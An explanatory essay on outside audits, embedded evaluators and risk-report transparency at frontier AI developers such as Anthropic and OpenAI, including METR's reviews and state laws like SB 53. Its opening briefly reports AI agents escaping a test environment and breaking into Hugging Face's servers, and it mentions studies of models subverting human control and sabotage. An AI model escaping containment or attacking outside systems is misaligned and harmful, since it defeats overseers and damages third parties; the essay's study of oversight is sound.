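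Pressure to give outsiders closer access grew after July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

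Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The depth of access is closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but the arrangement falls well short of AAL-3, under which auditors could examine anything and would answer to an oversight body.

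OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Both projects could be valuable, but neither is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework.

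NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but he considers the assessors credible and welcomes it as a voluntary step by OpenAI.

### Objections to outside scrutiny

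Companies worry that reviewers could leak what they learn about how a company trains its models or protects its model weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They recommend vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and giving each one only the access they need. Banks and cloud providers already let outsiders inspect their security in this way, and such inspections can reveal weaknesses before a thief finds them.

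The worry has not stopped Anthropic from letting evaluators in, but it limits what they can tell the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster, though METR was free to report this.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An AAL-2 audit at the estimated minimum price would cost a thousandth of that. For a small developer, the fees and management time could be prohibitive. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies can reduce the burden by appointing one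 person to deal with the reviewers and by first fixing obvious problems in an internal review.

A more serious problem arises when the company pays its own auditor, because an auditor who wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues take this as one of the lessons of Enron. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company, require a waiting period before people move between the auditor and the company, and limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15%, but Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers. At AAL-3, the auditor's funding would have to come from a source other than the audited company. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors also have a reputation to protect, though this did not prevent scandals such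 as Enron.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that in September Anthropic was still paying Accenture to evaluate it, although it said pooled or government funding would be better.

Changing who pays would not make evaluators fully independent, because they also depend on companies for access. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

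*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its social ties to AI company employees would disqualify an accountant, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Gyges is right about the authority, and METR itself discloses the ties. But METR is at least some check. Although it cannot compel Anthropic to do anything, it can embarrass the company by telling readers how much evidence was withheld, as it has done.

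An audit can also become a box-ticking exercise, in which a company puts every control in place but remains unsafe. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. If a company refused access without good reason, auditors would assume the worst. The OpenAI pilots give assessors less freedom because the two sides agree on the scope beforehand. But Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell what it could not examine.

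Finally, employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, hold shares that would lose value if a release were delayed, or are unsure what their confidentiality agreements allow. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous reporting, whistleblower protection and clear rules about what staff may share.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why such rules matter. On 9 October 2026, the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI had brought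 in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

The public evidence does not show who is right. But an employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over how he communicated with an evaluator may well say less to the next evaluator, even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss him. The researchers feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

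All these inspections depended on the companies' consent. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028, which leaves little more than a year to find enough qualified auditors. Companies subject to the law will not be able to withdraw quietly partway through an audit, as they could in METR's pilot.

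## What companies should report publicly

An auditor may learn much about a company that the public never does. The researchers who proposed grades and audits therefore also want companies to publish more, but they disagree about how much publishing can achieve without an inspection.

### What researchers want companies to publish

Alaga and colleagues made transparency one of the criteria in their rubric. Graders look for clear commitments, with enough detail for a third party to implement the framework. They also look for the reasons behind each choice and, ideally, the results of any audits. Without the reasons, a reader cannot challenge a threshold. xAI, for example, set a limit on answering restricted questions but did not explain why answering one in twenty would be safe and one in ten would not.

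Even a clear framework reveals little about how dangerous a particular model is. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Policymakers could use this information to write better-targeted rules, and other developers could use it to manage their own risks. Reporting to several audiences would also let a company give officials findings that are too sensitive to publish.

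METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) proposes tiers of disclosure instead of a single standard. It also covers models that companies use only internally, which matter because a company may use a model in its own research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for model reports, the documents in which companies describe their safety tests of a new model. The first version of STREAM covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological dangers. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: how relevant the test is to a real threat, how it was built and graded, how the company drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people or other models performed for comparison, and how the company interprets the results.

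If a company reports only that its model answered 60% of the questions in a virology test, readers cannot tell whether an expert would have scored 50% or 90%, whether the tested version refuses dangerous questions, or what score would have made the company add safeguards. OpenAI's published biological tests of o1-preview, a 2024 model, had a similar problem. An independent analyst quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* credited OpenAI for sharing the tests, but could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk.

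Developers can use STREAM as a checklist when they write a report, and outsiders can use it to judge one. It does not define an acceptable score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that several developers already share the details of their tests with government safety institutes, but publishing those details would let a wider range of experts suggest better methods. A separate standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations.

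### How far publication can go

Brundage and colleagues favour audits because they think transparency alone cannot give outsiders justified trust in a company. Many of the most important details are confidential, and most readers lack the expertise to interpret the rest.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' claims, because most claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She would rather have companies and outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but would not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions.

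Cotra expects three benefits from public reporting. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they find legally and socially difficult to share in private. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. Readers could tell which evaluators do good work, so a company would gain less by choosing a friendly one.

The two positions are partly compatible. Brundage and colleagues do not oppose publication, and Cotra accepts that evaluators must sometimes redact trade secrets. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts METR had used. The disagreement matters most when a company will not release the evidence behind a conclusion. An audit can then still provide some assurance if readers have good reason to trust the auditor, but Cotra's approach loses much of its value.

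Even a company that welcomes reviewers has to decide what to publish afterwards. Homewood and colleagues describe four options for a compliance review:

- The company can publish nothing. This protects its secrets and may encourage staff to speak freely, but outsiders gain no assurance.
- It can state that a review took place. This costs almost nothing, but a company that failed could publish the same statement as one that passed.
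- It can publish a summary. Readers then learn the main findings, though a summary may leave out the awkward ones, especially if the company writes it.
- It can publish a detailed report. Experts can then check the reviewer's reasoning, but the company has more to redact and more reason to keep the review narrow.

A summary by the reviewer is probably the least that would reassure a sceptical outsider, because anything less need not include the result.

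Reporting duties may also discourage companies from looking for risks. A company that finds a dangerous ability in testing has to publish bad news that it could have avoided by skipping the test. STREAM aims to improve reporting of the tests that companies do run, which doesn't remove this incentive. Making companies list the risks they haven't tested for, or letting someone else choose the tests, would help.

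### Anthropic's February risk report

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in publishing arguments about risk and letting outsiders criticise them. METR first reviewed one of its risk reports in October 2025. In that report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative, was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. In a review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

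METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. In that part, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the published evidence wasn't enough to show it.

Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

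The miscount is embarrassing, but the small sample may well matter more. Suppose a company asks ten employees whether a model could do their job, nine say no and one does not reply. Counting the missing reply as a no turns zero out of nine into zero out of ten. If the employees are a random sample, an analyst can work out the largest share of all staff, *p*, who might have said yes, by finding the value at which nine noes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

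(1 − *p*)⁹ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 28%

With ten noes, the share falls to 26%, so the mistake barely changes the result. But even without the mistake, the survey could not rule out that a quarter of the staff would say yes.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the period before a model can fully automate research. A model that cannot replace researchers may still greatly speed up their work, which could also be dangerous.

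If METR had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released the model, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. Readers therefore had much less reason to believe Anthropic in February than in May. A grader who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed this difference.

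METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, along with other evidence that might give earlier warning. It also published a second version of its review, covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The review seems to have improved the report, but only after the original had been public for more than two months.

Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the February report. But the report relied substantially on material that Anthropic kept private, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, since a report with few redactions can still omit much of the evidence.

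### The August report and the redacted assessment

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

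The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's own policy uses a factor of two. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force since July sets two conditions for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation explains the increase, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

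In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already, and that the August report had understated the acceleration. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it was misleading because it left out Anthropic's own doubt about whether its models had crossed the threshold.

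Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had just told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had done so. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

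METR's findings came from a separate assessment published the same day as its review. For the assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

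Readers can examine part of the evidence for this. METR analysed Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks and estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The published figures alone are therefore compatible with either a small or a very large acceleration.

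METR's confidence in its conclusion rested partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts would be most useful for such evidence, since they might interpret it differently.

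Anthropic's reason for withholding the details is that they could help other developers move faster. This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing material would have this effect.

The terms of METR's reviews have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review of another section of the August report, though it redacted nothing. For the November assessment, METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. Yet Anthropic withheld far more evidence from the public in November. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence, including more that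 the company will not let it publish. The October reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team had seen data on how the company trains its models.

Anthropic's policy allows for outside review of its risk reports. When the company introduced version 3.0 of the policy, it promised that in certain circumstances external reviewers would see a report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review. It had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought it should do so for at least the next report. METR's reviews of the August report appeared later.

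On 27 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company refused on 4 December. Writing for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

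The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. He acknowledged the case for not publishing commercial secrets but argued that Anthropic could still show them to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has a good point, since Anthropic's stated worry is that rivals would learn from the material, and they would not if the committee kept it secret. The remaining objection is that every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

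In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions because the assessment would not have been released without them, but wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already makes large developers publish some of what the researchers want.

| Subject | What researchers ask for | What SB 53 requires |
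|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Clear commitments, with reasons and enough detail to implement | A published framework |
| Tests of a new model | Enough detail to judge the quality of each test | A published summary of the risk assessments and their results |
| Models used only internally | Information about their risks | Regular summaries of risk assessments, sent to the state's emergency office |
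| Outside evaluation | The findings and the evidence behind them | A statement of how far outside evaluators took part |
| Redactions | An explanation of whether the conclusions depend on missing evidence | A description and justification where possible, and an unredacted copy kept for five years |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Faster reports may help officials respond to an accident, but they do not show whether a company's argument about future risks is sound.

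California's law comes closest to the researchers' proposals on redactions. A company can remove trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must keep the originals, so an investigator may be able to compare the two later. The law is weaker on evidence because it generally requires only summaries, and METR found the miscounted answer in Anthropic's February report in a summary of a staff survey.
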